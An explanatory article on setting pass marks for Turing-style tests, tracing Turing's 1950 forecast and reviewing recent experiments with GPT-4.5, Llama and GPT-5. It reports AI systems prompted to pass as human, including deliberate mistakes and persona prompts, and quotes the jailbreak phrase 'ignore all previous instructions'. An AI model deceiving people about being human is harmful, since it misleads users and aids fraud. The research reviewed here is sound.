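# Setting pass marks for Turing-style tests, and the risk of over-trusting a fluent machine

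## What a Turing-style test is, and why it came without a pass mark

A Turing-style test is a typed conversation in which a person tries to work out whether a hidden partner is a human or a machine. If people get it wrong often enough, the organisers say the machine has passed. All such tests are based on a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and offered the game in its place. Others have since staged it many times. The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019, and about 1.5 million people later played an online version called "Human or Not?", according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

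Defining "often enough" requires a number or a comparison. The pass rate, which some papers call the win rate, is the share of conversations in which the interrogator, the person who asks the questions, judges the machine to be the human. The pass mark is the pass rate, or the comparison with humans, that a machine must reach to pass. Many people have treated a well-known percentage in Turing's 1950 paper as his pass mark, but several scholars who have reread the texts say it was only a forecast.

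### The imitation game

Turing began with a game played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The interrogator questions them and receives typed answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices can't be used to identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and he may lie. If asked about his hair, for example, he can claim to have strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she was the woman wouldn't help, since the man could say the same.

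A machine then takes the man's part. It tries to cause a wrong identification while the human player tries to help the interrogator reach the right one. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, and Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He kept the players out of sight to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for "its inability to shine in beauty competitions".

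Turing had tried something similar with chess two years earlier. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the passage from Turing's 1948 report. A poor chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another, who is either a second poor player or an operator carrying out a program by hand with paper and pencil (a "paper machine"). Turing remarked that the first player might find it hard to tell which opponent he faced. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) traces two ideas in the later test to this experiment: that physical features should not count, and that an intelligent machine may make mistakes. The 1948 passage gives no figure for how often the player should be wrong.

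Readers have disagreed about whom the machine is supposed to imitate. In Turing's first wording, it replaces a man who was posing as a woman, so read literally, the machine has to pose as a woman too. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thinks it unlikely that Turing meant this. Later in the same paper, Turing gives the part of B, the machine's human competitor, to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine had to "pretend to be a man". In today's tests, which follow Copeland's reading, the machine has to pass for a human of either sex.

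### Three parties or two

The hidden parties in a Turing-style test, human or machine, are usually called witnesses, a word Turing used himself. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also mentioned the two-party form in 1950. He wrote that without player B, one of the two witnesses, the game resembles a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

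In a three-party test, an interrogator questions two witnesses, one human and one machine. Suppose the interrogator asks both, "What is the worst job you ever had?" X replies, "washing up in a hotel, hands stank of bleach til xmas". Y replies, "Probably data entry. Dull work but I liked the people." The interrogator asks Y what the office smelled of, and Y writes, "Carpet, mostly. And somebody's soup." The interrogator has only the words, the spelling and the length of the pauses to judge by. In a two-party test, the interrogator would see only Y's replies and would have no other witness to compare them with.

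The format changes what a pass rate means. In a three-party test, an interrogator who guesses at random will pick the machine as the human half the time, so a machine that nobody can tell from a human should score about 50 per cent. A two-party test has no such baseline. A suspicious interrogator may call nearly everybody a machine, including the humans, so a pass rate of 40 per cent is hard to interpret unless the organisers report how often the human witnesses passed for human.

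### What Turing said about doing well

After introducing the machine, Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He was comparing the two games and gave no percentage. To apply his test, an organiser would have to run both games and compare the error rates. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 30 games out of 100, the machine would need to fool them in 30, but if men succeeded in only 10, the machine would need only 10.

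Copeland argues that the man-woman game is part of how the test is scored, though other commentators have dismissed it as a red herring. Proudfoot gives the same rule, that the machine does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does. Hardly anyone has scored a test this way. Temtsin and colleagues did so with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and only one interrogator took it for the human. They say they know of no earlier study that followed Turing's instructions.

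Eight pages later, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would not have "more than 70 per cent. chance" of making the right identification. That implies a pass rate of at least 30 per cent, which would be a modest standard. In a three-party test, random guessing would be right half the time, so an interrogator who is right seven times in ten can still tell the machine from the human fairly well.

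Turing described the test again in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jury deals with one witness at a time and judges "quite a number of times", and the witness is sometimes a man rather than a machine. The machine passes only if its pretence is "reasonably convincing" and fools a considerable part of the jury, but Turing didn't specify what proportion that meant.

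Turing said that the jurors "should not be expert about machines", which makes the test somewhat easier for the machine. Historians have offered several explanations for this condition. In his 1948 report, Turing had observed that people see little intelligence in a thing whose behaviour they can explain and predict. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) infers from this that he expected experts to explain the machine's intelligence away, and adds that a verdict from ordinary people would show a change in public opinion. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) suggests instead that he was teasing critics who felt sure of human superiority, and that a machine an ordinary person could not pick out in a blind test would make his point. These explanations are reconstructions of his motives, and they could all be true.

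### How a forecast became a pass mark

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four variants of Turing's replacement question and finds the 70 per cent sentence the least vague, which is why promoters of practical tests adopted it. It specifies a percentage, a time limit and a type of judge, and an organiser who relies on it can skip the man-woman game.

In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the Royal Society in London used 30 per cent as the pass mark. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes the event as the first time a machine passed the Turing test.

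The text gives this reading some support. Turing offered the sentence as his answer to the "more accurate form of the question", and the words "so well that" suggest a level of play he thought worth waiting for. Later in the paper he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". The experiment would need a threshold to bear out the forecast, and the forecast contains one.

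Fulfilling a forecast is not the same as passing a test. A coach who predicts that a pupil will run a mile in six minutes by spring has not said what time wins the race. Turing introduced the forecast as one of "my own beliefs", and a few lines later he defended conjectures as useful, so long as writers keep them apart from proved facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges are "adjustable parameters" of the test, and Turing fixed them only for his prediction. Temtsin and colleagues say that the 2014 event wrongly used a prediction as a criterion.

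In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot reports that in the 1952 broadcast Turing expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". If 70 per cent after five minutes had been his idea of a pass, his forecast for the first pass would have moved from around 2000 to after 2050 in the two years since his 1950 paper. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that in 1950 he was forecasting a partial success, well short of what he would have called passing.

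Even if 30 per cent is treated as the mark, Eugene Goostman's 2014 result was not the first to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991 and that Cleverbot did better still in 2011, so Eugene Goostman would have come third at best. The entry adds that all of these trials were very small. None of them gave strong grounds for a claim about the average interrogator, which is what the forecast was about, so the 2014 result falls short even with 30 per cent as the mark.

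Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant the figure to be used. Two sentences after it, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads this as the same belief in plain language, and the 30 per cent as a round number to illustrate the cultural change. He argues that the game was a thought experiment, and that Turing varied its conditions because he was not writing a laboratory protocol. Temtsin and colleagues instead treat the 1950 rules as instructions to follow exactly, but neither view makes 70 per cent the pass mark.

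Turing could leave the pass mark open because he was asking whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", which does not require a precise definition of "do well". He considered the suggestion that somebody should try the experiment straight away, with a number of interrogators and proper statistics, but put it aside. Anyone who reports a result for a particular chatbot does need a pass mark, so later evaluators have had to choose their own, often 50 per cent.

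### Passing for human and deserving reliance

Whatever the pass mark, a pass rate measures how often people took a machine for a human. It doesn't measure how dependable the machine is, though the two are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance for a given task. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its trustworthiness for the task warrants.

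A traveller on a railway platform asks a friendly man when the last train leaves. He says 11.10 without hesitating, and tells a story about the night he missed it. The departure board behind him shows 10.52. Only the man could pass for human, but the board is right and he is remembering last year's timetable. A traveller who believes him because of his easy manner and ignores the board has overtrusted him. He might still be an excellent person to ask about where to eat, because trustworthiness depends on the task.

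Turing's paper has its own example of one property without the other. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it may have been a slip, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would not try to get its sums right. Perfect arithmetic would expose it, so it would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. Such a machine would pass more often by giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

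## Deciding what a pass is meant to show

Before choosing a pass mark, an evaluator has to decide what a pass is meant to show. When judges often mistake a machine for a human, people have taken this as evidence that the machine thinks, that it resembles us, that it could deceive us, or that it is good enough to sell. For each claim, the evaluator can err by accepting it when it is untrue (a false pass) or by not accepting it when it is true (a false fail). These errors usually harm different people, so how strict the pass mark should be depends on the claim.

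### Thinking, and seeming to think

The oldest claim is that a machine that does well in Turing's game thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more modest version. Suppose a machine is questioned by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. If it passes as human at a high rate over many trials, we have "at least prima facie reason" to think it intelligent, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion.

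A machine that fails may still be intelligent. The encyclopedia's example is a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which will lose whenever the interrogator asks, "Are you a machine?" An evaluator who is testing for thought should therefore treat a fail as inconclusive. Otherwise, a false fail could lead researchers to abandon an approach that was working, and it could wrong the machine, if the machine has interests. A false pass harms people who then defer to the machine as they would to a thinking adviser.

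*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* adds the condition that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. On this reading, Turing wanted to know whether machines could learn enough to imitate human intelligence, and deception was only a playful means to that end. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, by contrast gave a very simple program scripted psychological prompts to see whether people would credit it with intelligence. The condition is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark about deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since he was describing a machine programmed for the game. But the worry behind the condition is reasonable, because the more someone tunes a machine to fool judges, the less its success shows about thinking.

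Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. He thinks a pass depends partly on the judge, as a score does in a televised cooking competition, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the others love. He draws here on Proudfoot, who also gives priority to how the machine appears to the judge.

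Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges from incredulous ones. A credulous judge has a friendly conversation and doesn't notice or care that the partner is a machine. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes hard for what the machine lacks, such as plans of its own or a concern for truth. In his view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have passed with credulous judges and failed with incredulous ones. He admits that the models improve almost daily and may already do some of the things he lists as missing.

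Even if a pass only records an impression, and people are rarely wrong about their own impressions, an evaluator can still be wrong to generalise from a few of them. Rapaport thinks it is better to ask whether a system has passed many such tests consistently, with many judges.

Rapaport worries about people who take a machine's answers at face value. When he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, he read in the AI-written overview that Grier was an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy. He was rather impressed until he checked and found two men of that name. He concludes that judges should "err on the side of incredulity".

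That is good advice for anyone deciding whether to credit a machine with intelligence, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the public already does. For her, a false fail is the worse error, because if she reports that people are unimpressed when they actually believe the machine, nobody will think to warn them. Rapaport himself thinks a pass is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of believing what a machine writes, since readers should check it whether or not the machine passes.

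### Humanlikeness and deception

Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who has run several recent tests, thinks the meaning of a pass has shifted. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he says machines can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He was discussing an experiment in which GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, did well by making the kinds of mistakes people make. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the full results, in which three systems had pass rates of at least 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen question how well the test measures intelligence.

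"Humanlike" could mean that the machine's writing resembles human writing, or that people miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5 (both since replaced) to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. Each judge saw one human and one machine answer about the same story and had to say which was which. More than 3,800 people served as judges, as did the models.

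On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5's answers still differed a good deal from human ones, and a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate them with 92.5 per cent accuracy, where chance would be 50. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge on the task where people scored 0.27, so people mostly failed to use the clues available. These were written answers, and live conversation may differ, but the result is a reason not to infer from a pass that a machine writes as people do.

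The difference matters to anyone who wants to replace people with a machine. Suppose a market researcher replaces a panel of shoppers with a model because judges couldn't tell its answers from real ones. If the pass was false, her client may launch a product based on opinions that no shopper holds. If she wrongly rejects the model, the client pays for a human panel it didn't need.

Other evaluators test for deception directly. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) say they ran their two-party test to measure how well a machine can fool people, because this ability could have social and economic consequences. Their judges took GPT-4 for human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent, but recognised real humans more often. Cameron Jones, who led the study, told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models"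 and that the models seem to be really good at it.

Here a false fail harms the people the machine later deceives. Bergen's examples are people a bot persuades to hand over a social security number, vote for a party or buy a product. A false pass is a false alarm, which wastes the time of those who act on it and may cast suspicion on honest strangers who write like a chatbot.

Engineering a machine to pass weakens the evidence that it thinks, but not the evidence that it can deceive people, since a fraudster would engineer it the same way. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* reports a comment by Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who assesses manipulation risks for the EU AI Office. He noted the irony that the model had to hide how well it writes, and thought the bar for "human" was probably lower than most people had expected. A low bar makes a pass weaker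 evidence of intelligence, but a fraudster only has to clear that bar. Judges in a test also know that a machine may be present, while a fraudster's victims may suspect nothing, so a test could understate the danger of deception.

### Conversing well enough to use

A buyer may only want to know whether a product can hold a useful conversation. Rapaport thinks AI has succeeded in this sense, since people now talk to computers every day to get answers and advice. He doesn't think the answers are trustworthy, though.

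Suppose a landlord is choosing a chatbot to take repair requests, and a tenant writes, "water coming thru kitchen ceiling, getting near the lights". She needs the chatbot to recognise an emergency, tell her to keep away from the switch and send a plumber tonight. She doesn't need to believe that she is writing to a person. If the landlord buys a system that can't do this, the tenant is left in danger. If he wrongly rejects one that can, tenants wait on hold for a human and the supplier loses a sale. He would learn more about whether a system can do the job by testing it on a few hundred old repair requests than from a Turing-style pass.

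### When a low mark is the cautious choice

Lowering a pass mark makes false passes more common and false fails rarer. A low mark is lax if a pass is meant to certify ability, but cautious if a pass is meant to warn of deception, because the warning comes sooner.

Suppose a system's developer claims that people can't tell it from a human in five minutes of typing. A games studio that wants to use the system for the villagers in an online game, and to advertise them as indistinguishable from human players, should demand strong evidence before accepting the claim, because if it is false, customers have paid for something they didn't get. A dating site that relies on its members to spot and report machine-run accounts should act on much weaker evidence for the same claim, because if it is true and the site ignores it, some members will send money to a machine.

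### Putting numbers on caution

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence has to be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the evaluator knows. Declaring the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false pass). Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(false fail). Each C is the extra cost of the mistake compared with making the right decision. Declaring is cheaper on average when

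p > C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false fail)).

Suppose a false pass is nine times as harmful to the studio as a false fail (the ratio is invented). The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), so the studio should declare the claim only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. If the ratio is reversed for the dating site, so that a missed alarm is nine times as harmful as a false one, the site should act once the probability is above 10 per cent.

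The studio and the site can have the same evidence and both be right to act differently. Suppose the evidence makes the claim 60 per cent likely. The studio's expected loss is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 if it declares the claim and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if it holds back, so it should hold back. The site's expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if it raises the alarm and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 if it stays quiet, so it should raise the alarm.

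These thresholds describe how sure the evaluator must be that the claim is true. They are different from pass marks, which apply to the share of conversations in which judges take the machine for a human. GPT-4.5's pass rate of 73 per cent doesn't mean there is a 73 per cent chance that people in general can't tell it from a human. That chance also depends on who the judges were and how many conversations they had.

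### Disagreement about the costs

The rule works less well when people disagree about how bad each mistake would be, often because the mistakes harm different people. If the landlord rejects a good chatbot, his supplier loses money, and if he accepts a bad one, the tenants suffer. The supplier and the tenants can therefore both apply the rule correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

An evaluator can narrow the disagreement, because the threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. Suppose the supplier thinks a false pass is twice as bad as a false fail, and a tenants' group thinks it is 19 times as bad. The supplier should then accept the chatbot if it is at least about 67 per cent likely to be good enough, and the tenants' group should accept it if that likelihood is at least 95 per cent. If the evidence puts the likelihood at 97 per cent, both should accept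 the chatbot and can stop arguing about how bad each error is. At 80 per cent, they will still disagree, and averaging their judgements of how bad the errors are would only hide that.

The evaluator can then publish the ratio at which the verdict changes, p / (1 − p), so that readers can apply their own view of how bad each error is. When p is 80 per cent, the ratio is 4, so readers should accept the chatbot only if they think a false pass is less than four times as bad as a false fail. If the evaluator has to give a single verdict, they should ask the people who would bear each error how bad it would be, and fix the relative weight of the two errors before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to choose weights that produce the verdict somebody wanted.

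Someone still has to choose whose losses from a wrong verdict should count, and the verdict should be published with that person's name. People disagree about what would count as thinking, so they disagree about both the probability that a machine thinks and the losses from getting it wrong. An evaluator who can't defend a figure for either would do better to report the pass rate and make no claim about thought.

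The table shows which error is usually costlier for each purpose, and which way a cautious evaluator should lean.

| What the evaluator wants a pass for | Costlier error | Cautious direction |
|---|---|---|
| To credit a machine with thought or intelligence | False pass: people defer to a machine that doesn't merit it | High mark; treat a fail as no result |
| To find out whether the public takes a machine to be intelligent | False fail: nobody warns people who believe it | Low mark |
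| To use a machine in place of human respondents | False pass: decisions rest on opinions that nobody holds | High mark |
| To advertise a machine as indistinguishable from a person | False pass: customers don't get what they paid for | High mark |
| To warn that a machine could deceive people | False fail: victims go unprotected | Low mark |
| To show that a product converses well enough | False pass, if mistakes could hurt users | High mark, with a direct test of the task |

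## Fixing the conditions: judges, time, comparison humans and prompts

Changing the conditions of a test can alter the pass rate as much as changing the machine. GPT-4.5 had a pass rate of 73 per cent when researchers told it what kind of person to play, but 36 per cent when they told it only to convince people that it was human. Anyone who quotes a pass rate should state who judged, how long they had, which humans the machine competed with, what instructions it had and how a weak control system did in the same test. Evaluators should choose the conditions and the control system before the first conversation, because afterwards they can see which choices would give the verdict they want.

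### Two tests with opposite results

Jones and Bergen released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. Interrogators had five minutes to question a human and a machine on a split screen. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at a time. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

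The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama had a persona prompt, which told them to adopt the character and style of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In other games, the models had a short prompt telling them that they were about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Both prompts included the rules of the game and some recent news. The table gives the pass rates over 1,023 games.

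| Machine | Students | Online participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a paper last revised in August 2026, Temtsin and colleagues describe a test they ran in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each of the 185 participants played in only one game. The interrogator sat in a room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and practised on a dummy chatbot before the game. Interrogators had no time limit. When they had decided, they stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, only one interrogator got it wrong.

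The same team also ran Turing's man-woman game 37 times. Only 16 interrogators identified the players correctly, so the men fooled the interrogator in 21 games. The machine did so once. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the figures for the two games, but its abstract and statistical tables support the figures given here.)

### Who judges

Every machine in Jones and Bergen's study fooled the online participants more often than it fooled the students. A possible reason, according to a statement from UC San Diego, is that the students shared "common ground" with their human witnesses, who were fellow students, and could ask about campus life. That may be only part of the reason, because the students did better with almost every line of questioning, including ones unrelated to the campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

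Jones and Bergen found that age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on how well people judged. But they relied on people's own reports of what they knew, and they recommend recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell a human from a machine.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), provides some evidence on experts. According to the September 2025 preprint, 1,916 people and 10 machine judges made 72,191 judgements on six tasks, such as captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. Most of these were displaced tests, in which the judge examines finished answers and can't ask questions. In the conversation task, people correctly identified human contributions 66 per cent of the time and machine contributions 47 per cent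 of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who spotted machine answers more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. In a separate experiment, ordinary judges practised with feedback after each attempt. They improved slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. Expertise therefore seems to help a little, and brief practice hardly at all, at least for judges who only read.

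Judges who can ask questions have a large advantage. When Zhang and colleagues let people question a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo live through a phone app, the judges were right every time. Sometimes the model's replies stated that it was an AI program and couldn't discuss a subject. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old when the preprint appeared, so the perfect score is little evidence about current models, but it shows that a machine can look more convincing in a displaced test than under questioning.

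Most interrogators don't use that advantage well. In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models learn from a great deal of writing about both. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators, so the tricks themselves may not have helped.

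Judges can also rely on a misleading clue. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 three-party games in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted that judges would do better than chance, since models have less Finnish to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. But 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges gave an opinion after each question, and in 23 of these 178 opinions they cited colloquial language as the sign of a human. Of those 23 opinions, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

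These judges were experts in Finnish, but many had an outdated idea of what a language model could write. Those who looked for known limits of language models seemed to do better, though the evidence was weak. Organisers who train judges should probably teach them what current models can do and which questions to ask, as well as telling them their scores.

The choice of judges depends on what a pass is for. Turing wanted people who were not experts on machines, and Temtsin and colleagues followed him by excluding people from the computer science and philosophy departments. Lay judges are right for testing whether members of a dating site would mistake a machine for a person. Testing a claim that nobody can tell a machine from a human requires experts who are trying hard, and probably paying those who get it right.

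### Machines as judges

In an inverted test, a machine does the judging. *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes one from Université Paris Cité. Seven language models from around the middle of 2025 each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. They recognised only 3 of 49 machines that had minimal instructions, and none of those with a detailed persona. They recognised real people in 123 of 140 tests, but this is weak evidence of skill because they called almost every partner human.

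People also did better than machines at judging speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that nine models given the dialogues from a spoken test were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Yet GPT-5 easily outdid people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where it could compare a human and a machine answer to the same question. A simple statistical program that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled examples also beat people, recognising 67 per cent of machine-written sentences in conversations. Machines seem to judge well when they can compare answers or learn from examples, and badly when they have to question one stranger.

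*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by turning 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study into a fixed test for automated judges. Results from machine judges are useful to a website that plans to filter accounts automatically, but they can't replace results from human judges if the question is whether people would be fooled.

### How long the conversation lasts

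Five minutes is the usual limit, probably because Turing used it in his forecast, and it keeps a test cheap to run. The online game "Human or Not?" allowed only two minutes and gave each player a single partner. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of those against machines. Temtsin and colleagues point out that players could also pretend to be chatbots to mislead each other. This makes the overall figure hard to interpret, because a wrong answer might mean that a player was fooled by a person imitating a machine.

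A short time limit favours the machine in several ways. In a three-party test, the interrogator must divide five minutes between two conversations. Temtsin and colleagues add that a machine can use up the time with long answers, leaving fewer chances for awkward questions. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that strict turn-taking and limits on message length can hide weaknesses that a freer conversation would show.

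Jones and Bergen tested the objection about time by running 396 further games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 had a pass rate of 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 had 56, while ELIZA had 17. Interrogators now asked each witness about 11 questions and still could not pick out the two newer machines.

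Llama also scored 56 per cent in the five-minute games, but that figure includes the students. Among online participants alone, Llama's rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent when the time tripled, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. Llama's fall could be due to chance, since there were about 150 games at each length. GPT-5's rate was also well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent with online participants, though the model differed as well as the time. Extra time may therefore help interrogators somewhat, but with 15 minutes they still did no better than guessing against Llama and GPT-5.

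Temtsin and colleagues prefer no time limit. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine and about 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. They recommend that organisers who run both games allow about 44 minutes for each, so that almost nobody has to stop early. Each game then takes far more time, which is one reason they ran 37 games against a machine while Jones and Bergen ran more than a thousand.

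The length of a test can be a poor measure of how much questioning took place. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, partly because they were answering someone else's questions at the same time. An evaluator should report the number of questions as well as the time.

The right length for a test depends on the claim it is meant to support. Five minutes is enough to support a warning about a scam that starts and ends in one short chat. Even a 15-minute test shows little about a fraud in which someone writes to the victim every evening for a month. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more for that kind of deception.

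### Which humans serve as comparison

In a three-party test, the machine's pass rate depends on the human witnesses as well as on the machine. For example, an interrogator might ask both witnesses what they did at the weekend. The machine replies, "not much tbh, my sister's dog ate a whole lasagne so mostly that". The human, a student who wants to get the course credit and go home, replies, "nothing". If the interrogator judges the machine to be the human, it may have won because the student wasn't trying.

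Organisers can reduce this problem by rewarding witnesses whom the interrogator correctly identifies as human. Wellyanto and colleagues did something similar in an all-human game, paying the witness and the interrogator five dollars each for a correct identification. Organisers should also report what they told the human witnesses. GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, but the people it competed with did not. Jones and Bergen suggest the humans might have matched it if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

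In a two-party test, the baseline is the human witnesses' pass rate rather than 50 per cent. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7 per cent of conversations. Human witnesses passed in 66 per cent, as Wellyanto and colleagues note, so judges could still tell humans from GPT-4 to some extent.

The comparison humans can also be impostors. Critics have long objected that the ordinary test is unfair to the machine, which has to lie while its human rival only has to be honest. In Turing's man-and-woman game, the man has to lie too, so his success rate shows how often a human deceiver succeeds. This baseline requires an extra set of games, and passing for a woman is a different skill from passing for a human, so the judges' error rates in the two games may differ for reasons unrelated to the machine.

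Wellyanto and colleagues adapted the idea to imitations of a particular person. In the human version, three people who knew each other well played together. One had ten minutes to judge which of the other two was a named friend and which was pretending to be that friend. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, to build a system that drew on ten years of the lead author's private messages. His friends chose the machine over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose him over the machine in 13 of 20. All three results are compatible with guessing.

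Those judges knew the man, but the rules barred their most useful questions. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. The rule makes sense for studying style and personality, but it would make the test far too lenient for a bank that wants to know whether a machine could impersonate a customer's son, since the customer could ask what her son gave her for her birthday.

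Organisers also choose which community the humans come from. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They conclude that a pass shows credible membership of one social world, and that the same model may fail in another. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a different format, with group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone was both a witness and a judge. This resembles an online forum more than a private interview does. People still sometimes took models for humans.

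### What the model is told

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate and raised Llama's from 38 to 56 per cent. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a determined person could make a model do, since a fraudster would also try several prompts and keep the best. But the result then applies to the model with that prompt, so "GPT-4.5 passed" is incomplete unless the prompt is named too.

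A persona can also lower the judges' expectations. Eugene Goostman's developers modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues see the same device in the earlier two-party test of GPT-4, whose prompt described somebody young, sassy, bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. A judge who asks such a character for the capital of Mongolia and gets "no clue lol" learns very little about whether it is a machine.

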